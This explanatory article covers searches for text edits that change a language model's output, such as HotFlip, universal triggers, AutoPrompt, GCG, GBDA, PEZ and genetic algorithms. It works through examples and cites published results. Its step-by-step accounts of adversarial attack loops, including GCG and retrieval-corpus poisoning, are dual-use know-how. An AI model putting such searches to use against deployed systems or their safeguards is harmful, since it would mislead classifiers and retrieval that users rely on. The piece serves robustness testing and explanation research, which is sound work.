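# Gradient-guided and genetic search for text edits that change a language model's output

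## What is being searched for, and why is it hard to find in text?

A language model takes in text and outputs a label, a score or more text. Small edits to the input, sometimes to a single word, can change that output, and for about a decade researchers have written programs to find such edits. Many of these programs are greedy, meaning that they go through the words one at a time and keep the replacement that has the most effect. Gradient-guided searches instead use the model's internal calculations to choose which words to replace. Genetic searches keep a population of edited texts, drop those that have little effect and recombine the rest. Researchers use both gradient-guided and genetic searches to test whether a model's output stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and to explain a decision by showing which edits would have reversed it.

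*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a software library for such searches, gives an example using a sentiment classifier, a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative. The classifier, built on the language model BERT, rated the one-line film review "Perfect performance by the actor" 99% positive. Changing "Perfect" to "Terrible" should switch the label to negative, since the review would then mean the opposite. Changing it to "Spotless" keeps the praise, yet the classifier rated that version 100% negative, so this edit exposes a mistake.

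A counterfactual text is an edited version of an input for which the model gives a different output, whatever the purpose of the edit. Both edited reviews are counterfactual texts, assuming that "Terrible" does flip the label. An adversarial example is a counterfactual text on which the model is wrong, because the edit did not change the correct answer. Of the two, only the "Spotless" review is an adversarial example. A counterfactual explanation is a counterfactual text, close to the original, used to explain the model's decision to a person. Counterfactual explanations also apply to inputs other than text. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

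Researchers use these terms more loosely than these definitions suggest. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, list adversarial examples and counterfactuals as two kinds of explanation. Adversarial examples show what would break a prediction, while counterfactuals show what the model treats as a valid opposite. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, add that minimally edited texts can also be used to detect unfair treatment and supply extra training data.

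### What the model computes, and what a searcher can see

A model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers, and computes everything else from these lists. A classifier outputs one score per label, usually scaled so that the scores add up to 100%. General-purpose chat models can also classify text when instructed to. For example, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tells the model that it is a sentiment classifier and must answer "positive" or "negative".

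A search for an edit starts with a target output, such as the label "negative". The loss measures how far the model's output is from that target. It is high for the original review and close to zero for the "Spotless" version. The gradient describes how fast, and in which direction, the loss changes when the embeddings change slightly. A query is one run of the model on one candidate text, and researchers usually measure how much computation a search takes by counting queries.

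The information a searcher can use depends on their access to the model. White-box access includes the model's weights and gradients, black-box access gives only the output scores, and hard-label access gives only the final decision. Suppose an edit lowers the positive score from 99% to 60%. A searcher who can see the scores knows the edit helped, but one with hard-label access still sees "positive" and can't tell that the edit made progress. Commercial services rarely release their weights, but they can still be attacked. In *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) changed an online sentiment service's output from negative to positive by replacing the word "I" with "Excellent".

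### One optimisation problem for both uses

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes the search for either object as a single problem. In slightly simplified notation, find the x' that minimises

d(x, x') + λ·d'(f(x'), y')

Here x is the original input, x' a candidate edit, f the model, f(x') its output on the candidate, and y' the target output. The distance d measures how far the candidate is from the original, and d' measures how far the output is from the target, so d' serves as the loss. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two distances.

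The film review shows what λ does. Let d be the number of changed words, and let d' be one minus the score for "negative". The unedited review has d = 0 and d' = 0.99, for a total of 0.99λ. The "Spotless" version has d = 1 and d' of about 0, for a total of about 1. The unedited review has the lower total at λ = 0.5, but the edited version has the lower total once λ passes about 1.01. Rewriting all five words would give a total of about 5, which is higher than the single swap's total at any λ. Since nobody knows the right λ in advance, Wachter and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the output is close enough to the target.

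In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that named adversarial examples, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues minimised a sum of this form to make image classifiers fail. Wachter and colleagues minimised a sum of the same form to explain automated decisions about people, and called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name".

The formula has no term for the correct answer. "Terrible" and "Spotless" both change one word, so if both flip the label completely, they score the same, and a search that minimises this sum may return either. Researchers dispute whether an attack differs from an explanation only in that the model is wrong. Anyone who wants only attacks or only explanations has to build that preference into d or add a separate rule.

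### Why images are easier

An image is a grid of brightness values, each of which can rise by as little as a thousandth. Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs until AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital photograph. An optimiser finds these changes in tiny steps, each following the gradient downhill.

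Text is made of discrete tokens, so it can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. For example, no word is 99 per cent "perfect" and 1 per cent "spotless". Embeddings are continuous, so an optimiser can nudge the embedding of "perfect" to lower the loss, but the result will almost never be the embedding of any token, so it doesn't correspond to any text. Replacing the result with a nearby token is also risky. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, point out that the gradient describes how the loss changes only near the current embedding, while the embeddings of synonyms may be far apart.

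Wachter and colleagues ran into a small version of this problem with a dataset of law students that codes race as 0 or 1. Their optimiser returned meaningless values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −0.4, so they ran it once with the variable fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then kept the result closer to the original. This works for one variable with two values, but a text of 20 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 30,000 would need a separate run for each of about 3.5 × 10^89 possible texts.

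The distance d is also harder to define for text. In an image, a small numerical change is usually invisible. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) observes that a truly imperceptible change to text is almost impossible, because a reader sees every swapped word. The edit should instead preserve the meaning. The 2019 survey by Wang and colleagues notes that counting changed words does not measure this, since one edit can leave a sentence's meaning intact while another with the same count reverses it. Text searches therefore rely on approximate measures of meaning, such as the similarity between numerical representations of two sentences, and inherit the errors of those measures.

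### How many texts there are

Suppose a search may replace words only with synonyms. Lei and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence about liking to eat lunch in a cafe, in which each word is either kept or replaced with a word from its own list ("love" for "like", "brunch" for "lunch"). If a text has 20 words and each has 10 synonyms, every position has 11 options, including the original word, so there are 11^20 possible texts, or about 6.7 × 10^20. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take about 21 billion years.

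Without synonym lists, any token in the vocabulary can replace any other, and exhaustive search of a short text is practical for one edit but not for two. A 20-token text with a 30,000-token vocabulary has about 600,000 single replacements, which the same machine could test in ten minutes. It has about 1.7 × 10^11 double replacements (190 pairs of positions, times 30,000 squared), which would take more than five years.

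The search is hard largely because the effects of edits do not add up. If they did, one could test the 200 synonyms one at a time and combine the best. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) measured two substitutions in a film review in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*. Inserting "get" raised the probability of "negative" by 2.9 millionths on its own, but by 4.8 millionths when "cinema" was already in the text.

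Those amounts are tiny, but they affect whether a mathematical guarantee applies. Lei and colleagues had proved that for two simplified kinds of neural network, edits show diminishing returns, meaning that a replacement never adds more later than it would have added earlier. Under that condition, a greedy search, which makes the best available replacement at each step, reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable score. The measurement by Liu and colleagues shows that a BERT classifier violates this condition, so the guarantee does not carry over as it stands. However, one violation of this size is no evidence that greedy search does badly in practice. Lei and colleagues also show that finding the best combination is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the text grows.

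A practical search therefore examines only a sample of the possible texts. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) describes these texts as nodes in a graph, where each link is a single-word substitution. A search follows some of the links until it reaches a text that flips the output or runs out of queries. It cannot guarantee that no closer text would also flip the output. This is a real drawback for explanation, which depends partly on the edited text being close to the original.

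In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), seven language models rarely found the smallest edit that would change their own predictions. The datasets described people or houses by two to four features each. A complete dataset had only 1,600 to 1,936 possible inputs, so the researchers ran the models on every one and found the closest input with a different prediction in each case. When asked for a change that would flip their prediction, the models usually gave one that worked but was larger than necessary, and they found a closest input 2.9% of the time on average. When asked for the smallest such change, they found one 14.9% of the time, but on the income data the share of edits that flipped the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, though the study found no clear link between a model's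 general ability and its success at this task.

Feedback between attempts does not always help. *iFlip* (2026) has a language model revise its edit over several rounds. In one example, the model had to make a sentence contradict a description of a man in a robe drawing designs in the dirt. The second round succeeded with a man cleaning a carpet indoors. The third put the man in the robe back beside him, and the classifier labeled the sentence "neutral" again. It gave the same label to a fourth version, which included the phrase "in total contradiction".

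### The four parts of a search

Morris and colleagues take any search of this kind apart into four components, and their library lets users mix them freely.

The goal defines success and is used to score how close a candidate comes to it. One goal is to lower the score of the correct label, and another is to raise the score of a chosen wrong label. A third, called input reduction, is to delete as many words as possible without changing the predicted label.

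The search generates candidates by applying allowed edits, which Morris and colleagues call transformations. These edits may substitute a word from a thesaurus or one with a nearby embedding, use a second language model to fill in a blank, or introduce typing errors such as swapped letters.

Constraints then rule out candidates that differ too much from the original. Typical constraints cap the share of changed words, require each replacement to be the same part of speech, or set a minimum similarity between the old sentence and the new. The choice of constraints can determine whether a search succeeds. One genetic search was originally reported to succeed on 97% of film reviews. When Morris and colleagues rebuilt it with stricter language checks, it succeeded on 73%, although the two versions also differed in other details.

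The search method decides which candidates to query and which to build on.

Because the parts are separate, some can be replaced while the others are kept. *Expanding Scope* (Liu, Cai and Qi, 2023) adapted English word-substitution attacks to Chinese. It kept a greedy search, but replaced the English lexical database with a Chinese one and added substitutions between characters that sound alike. In principle, a robustness test can be turned into a search for explanations in the same way, by removing the rule that edits must preserve meaning. "Terrible performance by the actor", which that rule would reject, then becomes an acceptable answer.

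Three of the 16 ready-made methods in the library, the greedy TextFooler, the gradient-guided HotFlip and a genetic search, show where the approaches differ:

| | TextFooler | HotFlip | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Lower the score of the correct label | Lower the score of the correct label | Lower the score of the correct label |
| Allowed edits | Words with neighbouring embeddings | Words picked by gradient | Words with neighbouring embeddings |
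| Main constraints | Word and sentence similarity, part of speech | Word similarity, part of speech, number of changed words | Word similarity, share of changed words, fluency |
| Search method | Greedy, most important words first | Beam search (keeps several best candidates at each step) | Population of texts, recombined over generations |

HotFlip uses the gradient to propose replacements, and genetic search uses a population to decide which proposals to keep. These are separate steps, so one program can use both.

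## How does a gradient show which token to change?

Testing every single-token replacement in the 20-token text above would take about 600,000 queries. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) showed how to estimate the effect of every replacement after running the model once. The estimate relies on a backward pass, which works back through the model from the loss to calculate the gradient at each token, so it requires white-box access.

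### A score for every replacement

Suppose token a stands at position i and a search considers replacing it with token b. The replacement moves the embedding at that position from e_a to e_b and leaves the other embeddings where they were. The estimated change in the loss L is

(e_b − e_a) · ∇L_i

Here ∇L_i is the gradient at position i, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The formula is almost exact for a very small move. HotFlip applies it to the whole jump from one token to another, as if the loss had the same slope all the way.

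Ebrahimi and colleagues derive the estimate by writing each token as a one-hot vector, which has one entry per vocabulary item, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. Replacing a with b lowers entry a by 1 and raises entry b by 1, so the estimate is the derivative of the loss for entry b minus the derivative for entry a. A model gets a token's embedding by multiplying its one-hot vector by the table of all embeddings, so the derivative for entry b is e_b · ∇L_i and both notations give the same number.

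The gradient ∇L_i does not depend on b, so one backward pass supplies the gradients for every replacement at all 20 positions. Scoring each of the 600,000 replacements then takes a short multiplication instead of a query.

Suppose a classifier is given "the film was good", and the loss measures how far its output is from the correct label, "positive". An edit that changes the label must raise this loss. Let the gradient at "good" be (−0.8, 0.3), and let the embeddings be (0.9, 0.2) for "good", (−0.9, 0.1) for "bad" and (0.6, 0.4) for "fine". Replacing "good" with "bad" moves the embedding by (−1.8, −0.1), so the estimated change in loss is (−1.8)(−0.8) + (−0.1)(0.3) = 1.41. Replacing it with "fine" moves the embedding by (−0.3, 0.2), which gives 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30. By this estimate, "bad" is by far the better replacement.

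The estimate can be badly wrong because "bad" is a long way from "good", and the slope may change on the way. Suppose the loss curves downwards, so that the true change is the estimate minus 0.4 times the squared distance between the two embeddings:

| Replacement | Estimated change | Squared distance | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | 1.41 | 3.25 | 0.11 |
| "fine" | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

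Now "fine" is the better replacement. The gradient at "good" doesn't measure the curvature, so the only way to find the better word is to put each one into the text and run the model forwards, which takes one query per word. Most later methods do this for a shortlist of the tokens with the best estimates.

### Several edits, and what HotFlip found

Each edit changes the text and therefore the gradients, so a search for several edits has to recompute them each time. Ebrahimi and colleagues do this with beam search. Each step runs the model forwards and backwards on the b best partly edited texts so far, estimates the effect of every possible next edit, and keeps the b sequences of edits with the highest scores. A sequence's score is the sum of the estimated effects of its edits, each calculated on the text just before that edit.

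With a beam width of b, making r edits this way takes about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring every possible edit exactly would take b × r × L × V queries, where L is the length of the text and V is the number of symbols. For 20 edits to a 200-character text, with a beam width of 10 and 70 symbols, the gradient method takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while exact measurement takes 2.8 million queries.

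The original HotFlip edits characters rather than words. It treats an insertion as a series of replacements, since every later character in the word shifts one place to the right. Deletions work the same way, except that the characters shift left. Longer series produce larger estimates merely because they contain more replacements, so the method divides each estimate by √(2N), where N is the number of replacements.

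Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on a character-level classifier that sorts news items into world, sports, business, and science and technology. They allowed the search to change at most 10% of the characters, and no change could produce another word in the vocabulary. With a beam of 10, the search made the classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the texts. When the wrong label needed only 50% confidence, the search changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In one item about the Soweto township, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from "world" with 57% confidence to "science and technology" with 95% confidence.

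These edits affected people much less than the classifier. Crowd workers labelled 600 items, half of them edited, and their median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the edited ones. Most of the edited texts therefore count as adversarial examples in the strict sense. The classifier's internal representations may explain its errors. After "past" was changed to "pas!t", the nearest words to it in those representations were "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor".

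Adding edited texts to the training data helped, but the search still succeeded 69.32% of the time, down from 98.16%. The error on clean texts fell slightly, from 8.27% to 7.65%. Training on randomly edited texts left the success rate at 95.63%, which suggests that the gradient-guided search was finding edits that random typing errors rarely produce. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mainly to the weaker search they used, to save time, when making the training examples.

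Replacing whole words gave very different results. Changing a word is much more likely to alter the meaning than changing a character, so Ebrahimi and colleagues required the two words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and did not replace function words. Under these rules they found adversarial examples with one or two edits for only 41 film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. The strict rules explain this low rate at least as much as the strength of the classifier does. One of the edits replaced "good" with "terrific" in a sentence that called Enigma a good name for a "deliberately obtuse" film.

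The estimate can also be used to find edits that leave the output unchanged. *OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) does this for classifiers that sort requests to a dialogue system by intent. It replaces the word that matters most to the classifier's decision with an unrelated word, drawn from the 1% of the vocabulary with the lowest estimated loss. The replacement probably changes the request's meaning, but the program keeps the result only if the classifier still gives the old label. Choi and colleagues used these texts to train classifiers to recognise requests they can't handle. On one English dataset, with a quarter of the intents known in training, a simple classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 34 to 78. The gains shrank as more intents were known, and on a Korean dataset with three quarters of them known, the score fell.

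### One trigger for every input

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) extended the estimate from single texts to whole datasets in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They looked for a trigger, a short string of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen label when placed in front of any input. Their search starts with a neutral string such as "the the the", attaches it to a batch of reviews, and averages the gradient over the batch. It then estimates the effect of every token in the vocabulary at each position of the trigger. This step took less time than a forward pass for every model they tried.

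HotFlip adds up the estimates, but this search uses them only to choose which tokens to test. It takes the k tokens with the best estimates at each position, runs the model on them, and ranks them by their actual loss. Wallace and colleagues found that testing more candidates greatly improved the triggers against a sentiment classifier, so the token with the best estimate often isn't the best token. Keeping several triggers in a beam added little for classifiers, but it helped a lot with models that answer questions about a passage.

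Wallace and colleagues excluded words with an obvious sentiment, because the search would otherwise return words like "amazing", which make a negative review look positive. The search then returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word cut it to 46%, and ten words cut it to 13%.

Other triggers were easier to interpret. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Putting the word "nobody" before the second sentence made one model label 99.43% of the pairs whose correct label was "follows" as contradictions. Not all of these are clean adversarial examples, since "nobody" can garble the sentence's meaning, but a model that read both sentences carefully would not label so many pairs as contradictions.

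Wallace and colleagues traced the effect to the training data, where "nobody" had the strongest statistical association with the label "contradiction" of any word in the second sentences. They then took strongly associated words directly from the data, without running the search. Adding "no" reduced the same model's accuracy on pairs whose correct label was "follows" to 2.26%. The trigger had exposed a shortcut that the model applied to thousands of inputs, which an edit to a single text could not have shown.

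The same check gave a different result for question answering. Triggers built from strongly associated words worked barely better than inserting the desired answer alone, so word counts could not explain the search's success. When each question was cut down to just "who", "when" or "where", the model chose the answer planted in the trigger every time, apparently because it was the right type of answer (a name, a date or a place).

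Strings like "zoning tapping fiennes" are easy to spot. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that looked natural to people and still worked. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also seeks natural triggers, arguing that simple rules can detect ungrammatical ones.

### AutoPrompt and GCG

A trigger can also help a model give the right answer. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used triggers to study what language models had learned before being trained for a particular task. They turned classification into filling in a blank. The model reads a review, a few trigger tokens and a blank, and the score for "positive" is the total probability it gives to words such as "marvelous" in the blank. The search changes the trigger tokens to raise the probability of the correct labels.

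At each step the search picks a trigger position, shortlists the k tokens with the best estimates, runs the model once with each, and keeps the token that performs best. It calculates the gradient on one batch of reviews and tests the shortlist on another, so a token must also work on reviews that weren't used to shortlist it. For the model RoBERTa, the search found the trigger "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With these words between the review and the gap, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% when the researchers used a sentence they had written by hand. For BERT the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%.

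Shin and colleagues treat such results as a lower bound on what a model knows, because a better prompt might draw out more. The bound is useful because neither model's weights had changed. But the winning prompt does little to explain how the model reaches its answers. It reads like noise, and they remark that a person would be unlikely to think of it by intuition.

Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, puts the same parts together in a slightly different way. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 in work on attacks against safety-trained models, but the loop works with any loss that has a gradient. For a classifier, take as the loss the negative logarithm of the target label's probability, which is high when the classifier considers that label unlikely. The loop then runs as follows:

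1. Choose a starting text, a target label and the positions that may change.
2. Run the classifier forwards and backwards once to get the gradient at each of these positions.
3. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the lowest estimated loss.
4. Make B candidate texts. For each one, draw a position at random, draw a token at random from its shortlist, and swap it in.
5. Run the classifier on all B candidates and calculate their actual losses.
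6. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the current text and go back to step 2, until the label flips or the queries run out.

With 20 positions, k = 256 and B = 512, the shortlists hold 5,120 of the 600,000 possible replacements, and each iteration tests at most 512 of them. AutoPrompt tests replacements at one position per iteration, whereas GCG compares candidates from many positions and can choose the one that lowers the loss most. Programs differ in step 4, and some draw a single position for all the candidates in an iteration.

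Nothing in this loop keeps the text close to the original. In terms of Freiesleben's formula, it minimises the distance between the output and the target but ignores the distance between the two texts. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) observes that GCG usually ends in gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words. Getting a readable counterfactual text requires limiting the positions in step 1, filtering the shortlists in step 3, or adding a penalty to the loss in step 5, as EPO does for unnatural text.

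GCG's results also depend on its random draws. Cardoso and colleagues ran it several times from the same starting text to find inputs that strongly activate a given latent. A latent is a direction in a model's internal activations that is meant to represent one feature. The strongest and weakest results from the same starting text typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation known from ordinary text, so one failed run is weak evidence that no suitable edit exists.

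### How far can the estimate be trusted?

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the gradient's estimated ranking of replacement tokens with their true ranking. The token ranked first by the gradient was the best one 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. A random guess from a vocabulary of 30,000 would achieve this about 0.003% and 0.03% of the time. The estimate is therefore much better than chance, but a search that always took the top-ranked token without checking would miss the best one about 91% of the time.

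These figures come from Su and colleagues' study of retrieval models, not from a classifier. Retrieval models represent questions and passages as lists of numbers and return the passages closest to a question. The search edits a passage so that the model returns it for as many questions as possible. Su and colleagues do not say which retrieval model or dataset the 9% and 58% come from, so the figures are a rough indication and may differ in other settings.

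In a second comparison in the same work, a search that tested 30 tokens shortlisted by gradient did as well as one that tested 900 tokens drawn at random. This suggests that the gradient cut the number of queries needed at each step by a factor of about thirty, not counting the backward pass.

Su and colleagues also found that a shortlist is more likely to contain the best edit when it is spread over the whole text. For a passage of 30 tokens, they compared the 150 best-ranked tokens at one random position with the five best-ranked at each of the 30 positions. The shortlist covering all positions contained the best candidate found by any method more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 13% for the shortlist from one position. Part of this gap would remain however good the gradient was, because the best edit is usually not at the position chosen at random.

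Cardoso and colleagues found the gradient's ranking less reliable in a newer test on 50 latents of the language model Gemma 2 2B. They took intermediate texts from GCG runs, drew new candidates from the 1,024 top-ranked tokens, and recorded which ones increased the latent's activation. Candidates increased it almost equally often at every rank, but the largest increases came disproportionately from the top ranks.

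They then drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, and this time the better-ranked ones improved the text more often. The estimate seems to separate promising tokens from hopeless ones, but it ranks the promising ones poorly. It also consistently underrates some useful tokens. When Cardoso and colleagues let the language model propose likely tokens, some of the useful ones came from the very bottom of the gradient's ranking, most of which were punctuation and formatting marks.

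The two studies don't directly conflict, since they measured different things on different targets. Latents are probably a hard case because some respond to just one token in the vocabulary, and the slope at an unrelated token may reveal little about where that token lies. Neither study covers flipping a classifier's label with a small edit. The best available evidence for that task is Wallace and colleagues' finding that testing a longer shortlist produced much better triggers. All three results support using the gradient to decide which tokens to test, but none supports using it to make the final choice.

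### Optimising probabilities instead of tokens

The methods described so far change one real text directly into another. An optimiser can instead move through the continuous space between texts, as it does with images, and convert the result to real tokens at the end.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) describes GBDA, or gradient-based distributional attack, which optimises a probability for every token at every position instead of a single edited text. The probabilities come from a table of scores Θ, with a row for each position and a column for each vocabulary item. With a vocabulary of 30,000, a 20-token text needs 600,000 scores. The score of each original token starts at 12 or 15 and all the others start at 0, which gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%.

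A model can process such a mixture because embeddings can be averaged. If the last word is "good" with probability 0.7 and "bad" with probability 0.3, the weighted average of the invented embeddings from above is 0.7 × (0.9, 0.2) + 0.3 × (−0.9, 0.1) = (0.36, 0.17). This average changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the loss has a gradient with respect to every score in the table.

The trouble is that no reader will ever see the average of two words. Guo and colleagues therefore want mixtures that are close to single tokens, and they get them with the Gumbel-softmax. For position i and token j, the weight in the mixture is

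exp((Θ_ij + g_ij) / T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv) / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. The g are random numbers, drawn afresh each time, so that different tokens come out on top in different draws. The temperature T determines how sharply the winner dominates. If two tokens have totals of 2 and 1, their weights are 73% and 27% at T = 1, but 99.995% and 0.005% at T = 0.1. At low temperatures the model thus sees something very close to a real token, and the gradient still exists.

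GBDA then minimises a sum of three terms:

margin loss + λ_lm × (unlikeliness of the text) + λ_sim × (1 − similarity to the original)

The margin loss falls to zero once a wrong label leads the correct one by a set amount. The second term uses a language model to penalise improbable text, which encourages fluency. The third uses BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token using contextual embeddings. All three terms have gradients, so one optimiser can handle them together, whereas HotFlip has to enforce its rules by rejecting candidates. After 100 rounds of optimisation, the program draws up to 100 real texts from the probabilities, stopping when one fools the classifier.

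This reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on news items and from 93.0% to 3.0% on film reviews, taking about 20 seconds per example. The edited texts stayed similar in meaning to the originals by an automatic measure, with most scoring above 0.8.

Guo and colleagues' own examples raise doubts about that measure. In one, "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration" becomes "There is varying assigned value", which is close to the opposite. In another, the European Union holds accession talks with Barcelona instead of Turkey. The classifier's new label for the first pair may well be defensible, so the edited text is a counterfactual but not a clear adversarial example. An accuracy of 2.5% shows that GBDA can nearly always change the output, but neither that figure nor a similarity score shows how often the classifier was wrong to change it.

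The fluency term does have a visible effect. Without it, the same story came out with "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations".

### How a good solution gets lost on the way back to tokens

Every continuous method has to convert its result into real tokens, and those tokens may not have the effect that the optimiser found. Suppose the classifier mislabels the text when given the mixture (0.36, 0.17). Drawing a token from the probabilities gives "good" 70% of the time and "bad" 30%. Taking the token with the nearest embedding gives "fine", which isn't part of the mixture but is the closest of the three words, at a distance of 0.33 against 0.54 for "good". A low loss at the mixture doesn't guarantee a low loss for any of these words.

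Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the quantity they minimise only approximates the loss on real texts. Some of the texts they draw fail even when the optimisation has succeeded, so the program draws up to 100. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites a more severe case from earlier research on soft prompts, which are freely optimised embeddings that correspond to no tokens. Replacing each embedding in a well-trained soft prompt with the embedding of the nearest token made performance much worse.

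One remedy is to return to the nearest token after every step, so that the optimiser stays close to real text. Wallace and colleagues tried this for their triggers and found it slower than the HotFlip estimate. The search can also get stuck, as the invented example shows. Moving from "good" by a tenth of the gradient leads to (0.82, 0.23), where the nearest token is still "good", so the search returns there and repeats the same step. Larger steps would break the loop, but they again rely on the slope far from where it was measured.

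Wen and colleagues' method, PEZ, avoids the loop by keeping two versions of the text. One is continuous and carries over from step to step. The other consists of the nearest real tokens, and PEZ uses it only to calculate the gradient, so every gradient comes from a text that the model could actually receive. PEZ then applies that gradient to the continuous version. In the example, the continuous version moves from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.82, 0.23), (0.74, 0.26) and (0.66, 0.29). These small moves add up, and the nearest token, which is still "good" after the first two steps, becomes "fine" after the third.

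From the same gradient, HotFlip ranks "bad" first because its formula gives higher scores to longer jumps in the right direction. PEZ arrives at "fine", which is closer to "good", so the slope at "good" gives a more reliable estimate of the swap's effect. Favouring nearer words may help a search that should preserve meaning, as long as neighbouring embeddings belong to words with similar meanings.

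Most of the evidence for PEZ concerns pictures. Wen and colleagues searched for short texts that describe a given image, fed them to an image generator, and measured how similar the new picture was to the original. On one dataset, eight tokens found by PEZ scored 0.697, close to the 0.707 of a captioning tool that used up to 77 tokens. Eight freely optimised embeddings, passed to the generator without rounding, scored only 0.408. A solution in continuous space can thus fail even without being converted to tokens, because it overfits the model that guided the search. The texts that PEZ found mixed apt words, such as "campfire" for a picture containing a campfire, with strings that are not words.

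An edit can also fail when its tokens are converted to text and back. A search works on tokens, but a deployed classifier usually receives plain text and splits it into tokens itself. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the search picks the tokens "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the classifier splits that word into "juic" and "y", so the model receives different tokens from those the search tested. This affected about 2% of tokens in their experiments and rarely made the attack fail. Since it can happen with any method that edits tokens, it is safer to convert the final tokens to text and back before counting an edit as a success, as they did.

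Drawing many texts from one set of probabilities also helps when the target model's gradients are unavailable. Guo and colleagues optimised the probabilities on GPT-2, whose weights are public, then tried texts drawn from them on a BERT classifier, using only its final decisions. The classifier's accuracy on news items fell from 95.1% to 8.8%, with an average of 107 queries per item. This works only if the two models share weaknesses, and it still requires a model with accessible gradients that does the same task.

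## How does a genetic algorithm evolve an edited text?

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of edited texts, runs the model on each one, and builds a new population mostly from the texts whose outputs came closest to the target. Each population is a generation, and the search continues until a text produces the target output or a fixed number of generations has passed. The algorithm needs no gradients from the target model or a substitute.

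### One generation by hand

A genetic algorithm can store each candidate text as a list of changes to the original, where each change consists of a position and a replacement. In an example from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), the original is "green grapes are very tasty". The list (2, apples), (4, highly) represents "green apples are highly tasty", and an empty list represents the original. Storing changes takes less memory than storing every text in full and makes the texts easier to combine.

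Suppose a sentiment classifier labels the sentence "positive" and the target label is "negative". The algorithm ranks candidates by fitness, which here is the probability the classifier assigns to "negative". The table shows four candidates with invented fitness values.

| | Changes | Text | Fitness | Chance (proportional) | Chance (softmax) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, quite) | green grapes are quite tasty | 0.1 | 10% | 14% |
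| B | (5, edible) | green grapes are very edible | 0.2 | 20% | 20% |
| C | (2, apples), (4, highly) | green apples are highly tasty | 0.3 | 30% | 28% |
| D | (4, rather), (5, palatable) | green grapes are rather palatable | 0.4 | 40% | 38% |

Selection draws two parents at random, with fitter candidates more likely to be drawn. In the simplest rule, a candidate's chance is its fitness divided by the total fitness, which is 1 here. Two independent draws include D at least once 64% of the time, but they still include A 19% of the time. Weak candidates are worth keeping because the effect of several edits together isn't the sum of their separate effects, so a change that does little alone may do more in combination. Some programs use a softmax instead, which divides exp(fitness / T) by the sum of the same quantity over all candidates. With T = 0.3, the default in the TextAttack library's genetic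 search, the chances are slightly more even.

Suppose selection draws C and D. Crossover combines them into a child by copying each parent's changes with probability one half. Where both parents changed the same word, it picks one of the two replacements at random. C and D differ at three positions, so there are eight possible children, two of which are copies of the parents. If the child gets "apples" from C and "rather" from D but not "palatable", it reads "green apples are rather tasty".

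Mutation then changes one more word. Say the program picks position 1 at random and has three replacements for "green": "emerald", "lime" and "unripe". It runs the classifier on all three versions, gets 0.28, 0.31 and 0.56 for "negative", and keeps "unripe". The text is now "unripe apples are rather tasty", the label has flipped, and the search can stop. If the label had not flipped, the program would make more children until it had a full generation, then start again with selection.

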